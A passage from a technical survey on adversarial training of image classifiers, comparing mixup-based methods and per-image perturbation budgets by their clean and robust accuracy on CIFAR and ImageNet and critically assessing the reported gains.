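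As with robust self-training, these figures probably understate the remaining loss of clean accuracy. None of these papers trains an undefended network on the same images for the same time, so it is unknown how much of the gain is specific to adversarial training. ViT-L/2's clean accuracy of 95.8% matches that of an undefended WideResNet-28-10, but the best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches about 99.5%. On the harder CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets, the best clean accuracies here are 82.5% and 76.9%, both about 14 points below those of the best undefended models.

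## Interpolated adversarial training

Generated images require a second network to produce them and long training runs to benefit from them. Averaging existing images, a technique called mixup, creates new training images with much less computation. Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced mixup in 2017 for standard training. In *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (2019), Lamb, Verma and colleagues combined it with adversarial training and reported almost six points more clean accuracy at the same robustness. Later tests with stronger attacks confirmed that clean accuracy rises but found that robust accuracy falls.

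### Mixup and manifold mixup

Mixup takes two training images, x_i and x_j, with labels y_i and y_j. It averages the images with weights λ and 1 − λ, and applies the same weights to the loss:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$$

$$L_{\text{mix}} = \lambda L(f(\tilde x), y_i) + (1-\lambda) L(f(\tilde x), y_j)$$

Suppose λ is 0.7, the first image shows a cat and the second a dog. A pixel with a value of 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image has a value of 170 in the mixture. If the network gives the mixture a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for dog, its loss is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.72. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Mixup therefore trains the network to change its prediction gradually between images instead of jumping from one class to another.

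The training program draws a new λ for each update, usually from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A smaller α gives mostly values near 0 or 1, which leave the images almost unmixed, and a larger α gives more even mixtures.

Manifold mixup does the same with the network's internal activations. If g_k(x) is the output of layer k, the program picks a layer at random, computes

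$$\tilde h = \lambda\, g_k(x_i) + (1-\lambda)\, g_k(x_j)$$

and passes the result through the remaining layers. With λ = 0.7, activations of (2, 0) for the cat and (0, 4) for the dog become (1.4, 1.2). Mixing the pictures first would usually give different activations, because the layers aren't linear.

### The algorithm

Each update in Lamb and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Mix a batch of clean images and compute the loss L_c.
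2. Attack the original, unmixed images with PGD, using their own labels.
3. Mix the attacked images with each other and compute the loss L_a.
4. Update the weights to reduce the average of the two losses, (L_c + L_a)/2.

They used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, with α = 1 for mixup and α = 2 for manifold mixup. The mixing itself takes almost no computation.

Their baseline also trains on clean and attacked images in equal parts, but without mixing. Clean images in training tend to raise clean accuracy, so a baseline trained only on attacked images would have made the benefit of mixing look larger. The clean images probably made little difference here, because the baseline's clean accuracy of 87.7% is close to the 87.3% of Mądry and colleagues' model, which trained only on attacked images.

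Mixing after the attack makes the perturbations smaller on average. Suppose PGD raises the cat's pixel from 200 to 208 and lowers the dog's from 100 to 92. With λ = 0.7, the mixed value is 173.2, which is 3.2 levels above the clean mixture. If both perturbations use the full budget, their signs agree half the time, and λ is uniform, then the average size of the change is six levels instead of eight. The method may therefore act partly like adversarial training with a smaller budget.

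### The reported results

Lamb and colleagues give error rates. On CIFAR-10, the clean error was 4.43% with standard training, 12.32% with adversarial training and 6.45% with adversarial training and mixup. As accuracies, their results for a WideResNet are:

| Training | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 43.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Mixup, no attack | 96.8% | 67.4% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
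| Adversarial | 87.7% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 45.1% |
| Adversarial with mixup | 93.6% | 66.2% | 50.1% | 45.1% |
| Adversarial with manifold mixup | 93.5% | 64.8% | 49.9% | 44.8% |

*All attacks have a budget of 8/255.*

Adding mixup to adversarial training removes about three-quarters of the loss of clean accuracy relative to standard training. However, mixup also makes undefended networks more accurate, and the robust model is still 3.2 points less accurate than a standard network trained with mixup. Against that baseline, the loss has fallen by about 60%.

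The gain was smaller on a ResNet-18, where mixup raised clean accuracy from 85.9% to 89.9% and lowered PGD-20 accuracy from 39.0% to 38.4%. On SVHN, mixup raised the WideResNet's clean accuracy from 93.9% to 96.5% but lowered its PGD-20 accuracy from 46.5% to 41.6%. Manifold mixup improved clean accuracy there by the same amount without the loss of robustness.

### Why mixing might help

Lamb and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that mixing increases the effective size of the training set, which fits the view that adversarial training lacks data. But Gowal and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test showed that mixed images add little variety, which weakens this explanation.

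The second explanation is that mixing compresses the network's features, so they keep less detail about individual images. To test this, Lamb and colleagues froze the features of trained networks and trained a small network on top to reproduce random labels for 10,000 images. Random labels can only be learned by memorising individual images, so a high score means little compression. The scores were 92.1% after standard training and 97.0% after adversarial training, but only 64.2% with manifold mixup and 71.0% with both manifold mixup and adversarial training.

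Compression can't be the whole explanation, though. By this test, the interpolated robust model's features are much more compressed than the standard model's, yet the standard model has higher clean accuracy.

They also derived a bound to show that mixing doesn't undo the effect of adversarial training. Let δ_i be the perturbation that the attack finds for image x_i. Under certain conditions, approximately,

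$$L_a \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|r_i\|_2 \le \rho_i} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i+r_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The right-hand side is the adversarial loss with a further perturbation r_i added to δ_i, whose maximum length ρ_i depends on the image and the amount of mixing. Since the mixed loss L_a is at least this large, reducing L_a also limits the loss under attack. A related theorem shows that L_a contains a penalty on steep changes in the network's output, which should reduce overfitting.

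The conditions are restrictive. There are only two classes, the network behaves like a linear function around each training image, and it already classifies every attacked training image correctly. The approximation is also accurate only when each mixture consists mostly of one image, but with α = 1, as in the experiments, the other image's share in the relevant formula averages one-third. The bound concerns training images, so it can't guarantee robustness on new ones.

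*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) proves a similar theorem for mixup without adversarial examples. It shows that mixup minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, and concludes that this gives robustness to single-step attacks. That robustness may not extend to attacks with more steps. In Lamb and colleagues' table, mixup alone has the highest accuracy of any method against a single-step attack, 67.4%, but less than 1% against a twenty-step attack.

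### Stronger attacks

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, tested their own implementation of the method with up to 1,000 PGD steps at 8/255:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-32-10, adversarial | 86.9% | 46.9% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| WideResNet-32-10, with mixup | 92.6% | 45.0% | 36.6% | 36.4% |
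| ResNet-18, adversarial | 83.2% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.4% |
| ResNet-18, with mixup | 89.5% | 42.6% | 38.4% | 38.5% |

Mixup seems to lower the WideResNet's robust accuracy by less than two points under a ten-step attack, but it lowers it by more than eight under a 100-step attack. Short attacks evidently overestimate the robustness of networks trained on mixed images more than that of networks trained without mixup.

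Balaji and colleagues were proposing a rival method, which gives each training image its own budget, and they may not have tuned mixup as carefully. They also criticised Lamb and colleagues for testing only up to 20 steps. The revised version of *Interpolated Adversarial Training* includes a 1,000-step attack, but on a ResNet-18 and with a budget of 5/255. Under that attack, robust accuracy was 56.2% for plain adversarial training, 54.4% with mixup and 56.4% with manifold mixup. Increasing the attack from 10 to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy by 1.3 points with mixup and 0.4 points with plain adversarial training. Mixup's larger drop agrees with the direction of Balaji and colleagues' result, but the difference is far smaller.

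Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) ran a second outside test of Lamb and colleagues' method in *Mixup Inference*. Their ResNet-50, trained with the method, had a clean accuracy of 89.7% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 46.7% under a ten-step attack to 43.5% with 50 steps and 42.5% with 200. They don't report results for a plain adversarially trained model under the same attack.

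Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021) also tested Lamb and colleagues' method against AutoAttack in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*. On a ResNet-18, the method raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 86.5% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 44.7% to 41.3%. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell by only 2.0 points. Lau and colleagues were also promoting their own method. They set α to 0.1 for mixup, which means about four-fifths of mixtures take at least 90% from one image. If they also used this setting for Lamb and colleagues' method, it could explain the small gain in clean accuracy.

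None of this implies crude gradient masking, where a network's gradients are useless to an attacker. Lamb and colleagues checked that attacks built on another network worked less well than direct ones, and that accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. These checks can rule out useless gradients, but they can't rule out that PGD just needs more steps to fool the network.

Their tests at different budgets support the suspicion that mixing weakens the attack in training. These are the accuracies of their ResNet-18 against 20 PGD steps:

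| Test budget | 0 (clean) | 1/255 | 2/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.9% | 78.6% | 71.5% | 56.3% | 39.0% | 25.3% |
| With mixup | 89.9% | 82.1% | 74.4% | 55.0% | 38.4% | 21.5% |

Mixup does better against weak attackers but worse against strong ones. Balaji and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a plain model with a perturbation budget of 2/255 instead of 8/255.

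### Attacking after mixing

If the trouble is that mixing weakens the perturbations, an obvious remedy is to mix the clean images first and attack the mixture. Lau and colleagues do this by looking for the perturbation δ that maximises the mixed loss itself:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \lambda L(f(\tilde x+\delta), y_i) + (1-\lambda)L(f(\tilde x+\delta), y_j)$$

Mixing images before perturbing them lets the perturbation use the full budget at every pixel. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) compared the two orders on CIFAR-10 and found that mixing first gave more robustness but lower clean accuracy. The order may therefore only move a model along the trade-off curve between robustness and clean accuracy.

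Lau and colleagues' full method also uses a normalising flow, a generative network that can run in both directions, to convert the mixed image into a code. The attack changes both the code and the pixels of the image that the flow produces from it. In their ablation on a ResNet-18, this double attack gave 82.8% clean accuracy and 47.5% under AutoAttack without mixing, 83.1% and 47.6% with mixing after the attack, and 83.2% and 47.6% with mixing before it. Almost all of the improvement in robustness over plain adversarial training therefore came from the new attack. With so little mixing, however, the order of mixing and attack could hardly have made much difference.

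Mixing is also possible at test time. Pang and colleagues average a network's predictions over 30 mixtures of the test image with other clean images, which shrinks any perturbation by the factor λ. This raised the PGD-200 accuracy of their interpolated model from 42.5% to 63.3% but lowered its clean accuracy by 5.5 points. The attacker in this test didn't know about the mixing. Pang and colleagues report that some benefit remains when the attacker does know, but RobustBench excludes randomised defences like this one.

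### Adversarial vertex mixup

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, interpolate between an image and its own attacked version instead of between two different images. They first extend the perturbation δ beyond the budget by a factor γ to reach a point they call the adversarial vertex:

$$x_{\text{av}} = x + \gamma\,\delta$$

The training image is a random point on the line from x to x_av. Its label goes from full confidence in the correct class at x to much lower confidence at x_av.

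On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues set γ to 2 and the correct class's target probability at the vertex to 0.1, the same as for each of the other nine classes. If the attack raises a pixel from 100 to 108, its value at the vertex is 116. Halfway along the line, at the edge of the usual budget, the target probability for the correct class is 0.55, compared with 1 in plain adversarial training. This lower target could let the network keep useful features that plain adversarial training suppresses. Lee and colleagues show in a simplified model with limited data that adversarial training gives such features too little weight.

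| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 86.9% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 87.3% | 50.9% | 50.6% |
| Adversarial vertex mixup | 93.2% | 58.2% | 53.6% |

*WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. CW-20 is 20-step PGD with a different loss function.*

On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.8% and PGD-20 accuracy from 25.2% to 38.5%. There are reasons to doubt these large gains. Changing only the attack's loss function reduces the gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 from 11.9 points to 6.3, and label smoothing alone provides half of the remaining gain. Lee and colleagues also warn that the method may not withstand attacks unlike those used in training.

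They also combined it with another defence, Feature Scatter, and reported 92.4% clean accuracy and 81.9% under 100 PGD steps. With the other loss function, accuracy under attack fell to 69.5%. On CIFAR-100, the combined model was slightly more accurate under a one-step attack than on clean images, which suggests that its gradients point the attack in the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how the method interpolates. They don't report AutoAttack results, which could well be much lower, as they were for every model with over 90% clean accuracy that Croce and Hein tested at this budget.

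### CutMix with weight averaging

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, used stronger attacks: AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, followed by MultiTargeted. They compared mixup with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the labels by area. Earlier researchers had found that neither helped adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues found that both do if the final model uses a running average of the network's weights:

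$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$$

Here θ is the current weights, θ′ is their average and τ is 0.999. With weight averaging, mixup raised robust accuracy by only 0.9 points over ordinary random cropping, while CutMix raised it by 3.1.

| Network (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Clean accuracy, cropping → CutMix | Robust accuracy, cropping → CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.1% → 80.6% | 50.5% → 52.3% |
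| ResNet-34 | 84.7% → 83.4% | 52.5% → 54.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 84.3% → 86.1% | 54.4% → 57.5% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 86.0% → 87.3% | 57.2% → 60.1% |

CutMix raised robust accuracy on every network, but clean accuracy only on the wide ones. The smaller networks may not have enough capacity to fit the harder images. On CIFAR-100, the largest network gained 6.1 points of clean accuracy and 2.6 points of robust accuracy.

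Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that mixup does worse than CutMix because blending two images destroys fine detail everywhere, while CutMix leaves it intact inside each patch. In their tests, mixup worked best at α = 0.2, which keeps most mixtures close to one of the original images, and robust accuracy fell as α increased. CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image.

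Weight averaging works like combining the predictions of many versions of the network, which helps most when the versions are equally good but make different mistakes. CutMix prevents robust accuracy from declining late in training, so all the late versions are good. Three of them had about the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that the other two didn't. With plain cropping, later versions get worse as the network overfits, so averaging too many of them lowers robust accuracy.

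CutMix adds much less when generated images are available. In the same team's earlier preprint, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, robust accuracy reached 63.6% with generated images and 64.2% when CutMix was added.

### Combining augmentations

In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that combinations of augmentations matter more than any single one. They attribute most of mixup's robustness to its soft labels, which spread probability over several classes. When they removed the soft labels, mixup's accuracy against a one-step attack fell from 21.1% to 3.9%.

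Their own method trains a generator network to produce perturbations that fool a series of randomly initialised classifiers. The final classifier then trains on images perturbed by the frozen generator, together with other augmentations, so it needs no PGD during training. Combined with random erasing and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, the method reached 92.3% clean accuracy and 48.8% under PGD. Training took about seven hours, while adversarial training took almost eleven.

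However, the robustness figures aren't reliable. The adversarially trained baseline has 49.0% accuracy against a single-step attack but 68.0% against PGD, which should be the stronger attack. The paper has no AutoAttack results, and a network trained only on soft labels and ordinary augmentations scores above 40% against the single-step attack. Lamb and colleagues' results for mixup without adversarial training show that this kind of robustness can disappear within twenty attack steps. Robust Alignment, a 2026 method covered later, instead interpolates between two augmented views of an image.

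### Mixup against a smaller budget

Mixup raised clean accuracy by 2 to 6 points but lowered robust accuracy under strong attacks by 3 to 8 points. Training with a smaller perturbation budget has a similar effect, so the relevant comparison is between mixup and the trade-off curve produced by varying that budget.

Balaji and colleagues' WideResNet does fairly well on this test. On the curve that Hou and Liu measured for a similar network, plain adversarial training has about 31% robust accuracy (PGD-20) at 92.6% clean accuracy. Mixup reached 36.4% under a stronger attack. Their ResNet-18 also gained more clean accuracy (6.3 points) than it lost in robustness (3.9). Lau and colleagues' AutoAttack result is less favourable. Their model lost 1.5 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained, whereas Hou and Liu's network lost about 1.2 when the budget was halved from 8/255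 to 4/255.

Both comparisons combine results from different training recipes. Balaji and colleagues trained plain models at eight budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, but they compared only their own method with the resulting curve. So mixup may be somewhat better than training with a smaller budget, but by far less than the original PGD-20 results implied. The evidence for CutMix with weight averaging is stronger, because the combination raised both clean and robust accuracy on wide networks under a demanding attack. Its gain of 1.8 points of clean accuracy on a WideResNet-28-10 is still much smaller than the 6.6 points that Wang, Pang and colleagues got from a million generated images.

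## Adversarial training with a separate perturbation budget for each image

Mixing images shrinks the average perturbation across the whole training set, including for images that could withstand a larger one. Balaji and colleagues instead give each training image its own perturbation budget. Their method, instance adaptive adversarial training, uses smaller budgets for images whose predicted class a small change can alter, and larger budgets for the others. On CIFAR-10 it raised clean accuracy by about four percentage points, with at most a small loss of robust accuracy under PGD. Later researchers have set per-image budgets by other rules, but several of the gains they reported shrank or turned into losses when the models were tested with AutoAttack.

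### The case against a single budget

Plain adversarial training aims for the same prediction everywhere within 8/255 of a training image. Balaji and colleagues argue that this radius is too large for some images. In their example, a perturbation of this size can turn a picture of a bird into something like a deer. A network that learns to classify everything near this picture as a bird will misclassify any real deer in the same region. For an unambiguous picture, 8/255 is too small, and the network ends up less robust there than it could be.

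Yang and colleagues' measurements rule out such an overlap between existing CIFAR-10 images. But the deer in the example isn't in the dataset, so the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues is better evidence. It suggests that attacks at 8/255 make around 3% of test images look like another class.

Changing the budget for even such a small share of images could affect accuracy. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted each batch of 128 training images by the network's confidence in the correct class and halved the budget to 4/255 for the four with the lowest confidence. Clean accuracy rose by 1.1 points and robust accuracy by 0.5 points under PGD and 0.4 under a similar attack with a different loss. However, the network already misclassified most of these low-confidence images, and they may not be ambiguous to people.

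### How the budgets change during training

The objective is the usual one with ε replaced by a separate ε_i for each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_i} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Ideally, ε_i would be the largest budget that never turns image i into another class. Nobody knows that distance, so Balaji and colleagues estimate it from the network's own mistakes. Training starts with a warm-up at a uniform 8/255, for five epochs on a ResNet-18 and ten on a WideResNet. Without it, the untrained network would fail on almost every image and the budgets would shrink straight away. After the warm-up, the program does the following for each image in each epoch:

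1. It attacks the image with a budget of ε_i + γ, where γ is 1.9 levels. If the network still predicts the correct class, ε_i + γ becomes the target.
2. Otherwise it attacks with ε_i. If the network withstands this, the target is ε_i.
3. If both attacks succeed, the target is ε_i − γ.
4. The new budget is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the target.
5. If the network classifies the clean image correctly, it trains on a version attacked with the new budget. If not, it trains on the clean image.

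Here is how the budget of one image might change after a ten-epoch warm-up:

| Epoch | Old budget | Attack at old budget + 1.9 | Attack at old budget | Target | New budget | Network trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.00 | Fails | Not needed | 9.90 | 8.19 | Attacked image |
| 12 | 8.19 | Fails | Not needed | 10.09 | 8.38 | Attacked image |
| 13 | 8.38 | Succeeds | Fails | 8.38 | 8.38 | Attacked image |
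| 14 | 8.38 | Succeeds | Succeeds | 6.48 | 8.19 | Attacked image |
| 15 | 8.19 | Succeeds | Succeeds | 6.29 | 8.00 | Clean image |

*An invented example, in levels out of 255. In epoch 15 the network also gets the clean image wrong.*

The smoothing in step 4 limits each budget's change to at most 0.19 levels per epoch. An ambiguous image's budget therefore takes more than 40 epochs to fall from 8 to zero, and no budget can rise above 27 in the WideResNet's 100 remaining epochs. The average settled at around 11, so the method isn't just a weaker attack. It needs more compute, since choosing a budget takes one or two extra attacks per image.

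The rule measures the distance to the network's current decision boundary, which may be far from the true boundary between classes, so a clear image that the network hasn't yet learned will also get a small budget. Balaji and colleagues show examples in which images with small budgets look ambiguous and those with large budgets don't, but they didn't measure how often this holds.

### Results

| Dataset and network | Clean: standard training | Clean: fixed budget | Clean: per-image budgets | Robust: fixed budget | Robust: per-image budgets |
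|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.2% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 95.5% | 86.9% | 91.3% or 90.7% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.9% | 55.1% | 63.9% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 79.9% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 25.5% | 24.4% |

*Robust accuracy is against 1,000 PGD steps at 8/255.*

Per-image budgets recover roughly 40–50% of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 gains 4.1 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.2 points of robust accuracy. Both changes are larger on CIFAR-100, with a gain of 8.8 points and a loss of 2.8. The CIFAR-10 WideResNet gains on both measures, but Balaji and colleagues report two clean accuracies for it, 91.34% in the main results and 90.67% in two later tables, with identical robust accuracies. Its clean-accuracy gain is 4.5 or 3.8 points, depending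 on which figure is right.

The networks also became about five points more accurate on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions such as noise and blur, which they hadn't seen in training.

The ImageNet experiments used a training budget of 16/255, four times the usual one. The attack was also easier to resist, because it had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class instead of any wrong class. For a ResNet-50, the results against 1,000 PGD steps were:

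| Test budget | 0 (clean) | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Per-image budgets | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

Accuracy rose by 11.7 points on clean images but fell by 13.1 points against attacks at the full budget. Two larger networks showed the same pattern. A fixed budget below 16/255 would also raise accuracy against weak attacks and lower it against strong ones, but Balaji and colleagues didn't train such a model on ImageNet, so these results can't show whether separate budgets were necessary. Training the ResNet-50 took 92 hours on 64 GPUs.

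### Comparison with a smaller fixed budget

On CIFAR, the method of Balaji and colleagues lies above the trade-off curve of their fixed-budget models, both with and without the warm-up.

At similar clean accuracy, per-image budgets gave higher robust accuracy than the curve Hou and Liu measured for similar networks. For a WideResNet with 90.7–91.3% clean accuracy, the curve passes through about 38–40% robust accuracy under PGD-20, while per-image budgets gave 46.5% under a longer attack. For a ResNet-18 with 87.3% clean accuracy, the figures are about 38% and 41%. The two teams used different training recipes, but their plain models at 8/255 had nearly the same clean and robust accuracy, so the comparison is reasonable.

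Hou and Liu also trained a ResNet-18 with randomly drawn budgets. It reached 87.6% clean accuracy and 39.2% accuracy under PGD-20, about a point above their curve. Choosing budgets to suit the images may therefore add only about two points of robustness on this network.

The warm-up trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Omitting it raised the CIFAR-10 WideResNet's clean accuracy to 92.6% and lowered its robust accuracy from 46.5% to 41.1%. On CIFAR-100, the same network gained 6.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 10.7 points of robust accuracy. Without the warm-up, the method has nearly the same clean accuracy as Balaji and colleagues' mixup models, so their robust accuracy can be compared directly. Per-image budgets beat mixup by 4.7 points on the WideResNet, and the two methods are nearly level on the ResNet-18 (38.1% and 38.5%).

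The method also trains on clean versions of misclassified images, which could raise clean accuracy by itself, and no experiment separates this effect from that of the budgets. The paper reports no AutoAttack results because AutoAttack appeared a year later, but the 1,000-step attack provides some reassurance. With the warm-up, going from 10 to 1,000 steps lowered the CIFAR-10 WideResNet's robust accuracy by 2.0 points, the same as for plain adversarial training. Without the warm-up, the drop was 4.0 points.

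### Attacking at the decision boundary

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, from Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, measures the distance to the boundary afresh each time. The margin of an image is the length of the shortest perturbation δ* that makes the network misclassify it. MMA training minimises

$$\sum_{i\in S^+,\; d_i<d_{\max}} L(x_i+\delta_i^*,\,y_i)\;+\;\sum_{j\in S^-} L(x_j,\,y_j)$$

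where S⁺ contains the correctly classified images, S⁻ the misclassified ones, and d_i is the margin of image i. As in Balaji and colleagues' method, misclassified images stay unperturbed. Images whose margin has reached d_max drop out of the loss.

To approximate δ*, the program runs PGD with an initial budget and then searches along the direction it finds. Suppose PGD with a budget of 8 fools the network. The program tries 4 in the same direction, and the network's prediction is correct. It then tries 6, where the prediction is wrong, then 5, and continues this way until it locates the boundary. If PGD doesn't fool the network at 8, the program tries larger budgets instead.

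Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at this point pushes the boundary away from the image. A fixed budget gives a weaker guarantee. If the budget is smaller than the margin, adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin, but if it is larger, training raises only an upper bound, and the margin may not grow. The budget is larger than the margin for the images near another class that worried Balaji and colleagues.

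Ding and colleagues report that MMA matches the best fixed-budget models without tuning the budget. However, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) found in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* that MMA was one point more accurate than plain adversarial training under PGD-20 but seven points less accurate under AutoAttack (44.5% against 51.9%).

*Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu, 2023) compared MMA with Balaji and colleagues' method on tables of income and credit data. MMA kept clean accuracy close to that of standard training, while the other method lost about as much clean accuracy as adversarial training with a fixed budget of 0.05 to 0.1. The networks were tiny, with 30 hidden units in total, so the results may not carry over to photographs.

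### Budgets that only grow, and attacks that stop early

Customised adversarial training (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020, *CAT*) starts every image's budget at zero. It attacks each image with its current budget plus a small constant η. If the attack fails, the budget rises by η, up to a fixed maximum; otherwise it stays the same. The same attack also produces the training image, so the method is about as fast as plain adversarial training.

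Cheng and colleagues also soften the labels, because they think a network shouldn't be fully confident about an image that an attack has pushed towards the boundary:

$$\tilde y_i = (1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i + c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

Here c is a constant and u is a random set of class probabilities. If c were 10, an image with a budget of 8/255 would have an average target of about 0.72 for the correct class, and one with a budget of zero would keep a target of 1. They report that adapting the budgets without changing the labels doesn't work well.

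One of their preliminary experiments suggests that a larger budget can hurt generalisation even when the network fits the training data. They trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, with budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 (about 2.5/255 to 7.7/255), then tested all three models at 0.01. Each model had a robust accuracy above 99% on the training images. On test images, robust accuracy fell from 69.8% with the smallest training budget to 66.0% with the largest.

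Cheng and colleagues' main results are hard to believe. On CIFAR-10 they report 93.5% clean accuracy, only 2.5 points below standard training, and 73% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The best WideResNet in the section on generated images reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, but it needed about 300 million generated images. Cheng and colleagues noticed that models trained with softened labels do better against PGD than against an attack based on the raw scores. They added a term to the loss to correct this and report 71% under the raw-score attack. Label softening has inflated PGD results in other work, such as adversarial vertex mixup, so the 73% isn't good evidence of robustness without an AutoAttack result.

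Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), keeps one nominal budget but stops PGD once the network misclassifies the image. With steps of 2/255 starting from the clean image, an image misclassified after two steps changes by at most 4/255, while one that is never misclassified gets the full attack. Most attacks are short early in training and lengthen as the network becomes more robust. Stopping early also saves computation, whereas Balaji and colleagues' method and MMA both need extra attacks or searches. The paper reports better clean accuracy with competitive robustness, but another team's AutoAttack results, given below, are much less favourable.

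### Larger budgets for confident predictions

Fakorede and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. They mainly want higher robust accuracy, and argue that a budget of 8/255 is too weak to produce useful training examples from images that are hard to flip. They set the budget with a formula that needs no extra attack:

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{8}{255}\, e^{\alpha m_i}$$

where m_i is the probability the network gives the correct class of the clean image minus the highest probability it gives any other class. With α = 0.58, an image with probabilities of 0.7 for the correct class and 0.2 for the runner-up gets a budget of 10.7/255. The possible range runs from 4.5/255, for a completely confident wrong prediction, to 14.3/255 for a completely confident correct one. A variant based on the spread of the probabilities never goes below 8/255.

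Large budgets make early training difficult, so Fakorede and colleagues use a uniform 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs. Their experiments allow the effect of this schedule to be separated from that of the formula:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8/255 | 86.2% | 51.9% |
| Per-image budgets, no warm-up | 84.4% | 53.9% |
| Warm-up at 4/255, then α = 0.1 | 88.9% | 51.7% |
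| Warm-up at 4/255, then α = 0.58 | 86.8% | 54.2% |

*WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10.*

With α = 0.1, all budgets lie between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255, so the method in the third row is nearly plain adversarial training with a long, gradual warm-up. Its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher than the fixed-budget model's, and its robustness is almost the same. Without the warm-up, per-image budgets lower clean accuracy. The gain in clean accuracy therefore comes from the warm-up, which anyone could use with a single budget.

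Raising α from 0.1 to 0.58 then lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and adds 2.5 points of robustness. On Hou and Liu's WideResNet, raising a single budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points and added 6.0 points of robustness under AutoAttack, which is slightly more robustness for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising a single budget above 8/255 might add less robustness, but Fakorede and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their rule may do no more than raise the average budget.

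Zhao and colleagues use a similar rule in fast adversarial training, which replaces PGD with a single gradient step to save time. Fast training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist the single-step attack and suddenly loses its robustness to all others. When they raised the budget for low-confidence images, this collapse became more likely, but high-confidence images tolerated larger budgets. Their method therefore ranks each batch of 128 images by confidence and assigns a budget of about 4/255 to the eight or so with the lowest confidence, 12/255 to the eight or so with the highest, and 8/255 to the rest. It also changes the labels of misclassified images and adds a penalty for unstable predictions.

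On a ResNet-18, the full method reached 60.4% accuracy under PGD-10, four points more than the method it builds on. The two were nearly equal under AutoAttack, at 48.08% and 48.06%, and their clean accuracy differed by only 0.2 points. Removing only the budget rule lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point and PGD-10 accuracy by 0.9. So the budgets seem to help clean accuracy a little, but most of the improvement under PGD is probably not real robustness.

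### Protecting parts of an image

The budget can also vary between the pixels of one image. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, set the budget to zero for the pixels that matter most for recognising the object. They reason that these pixels contain fragile but useful features, which a network learns to ignore under plain adversarial training.

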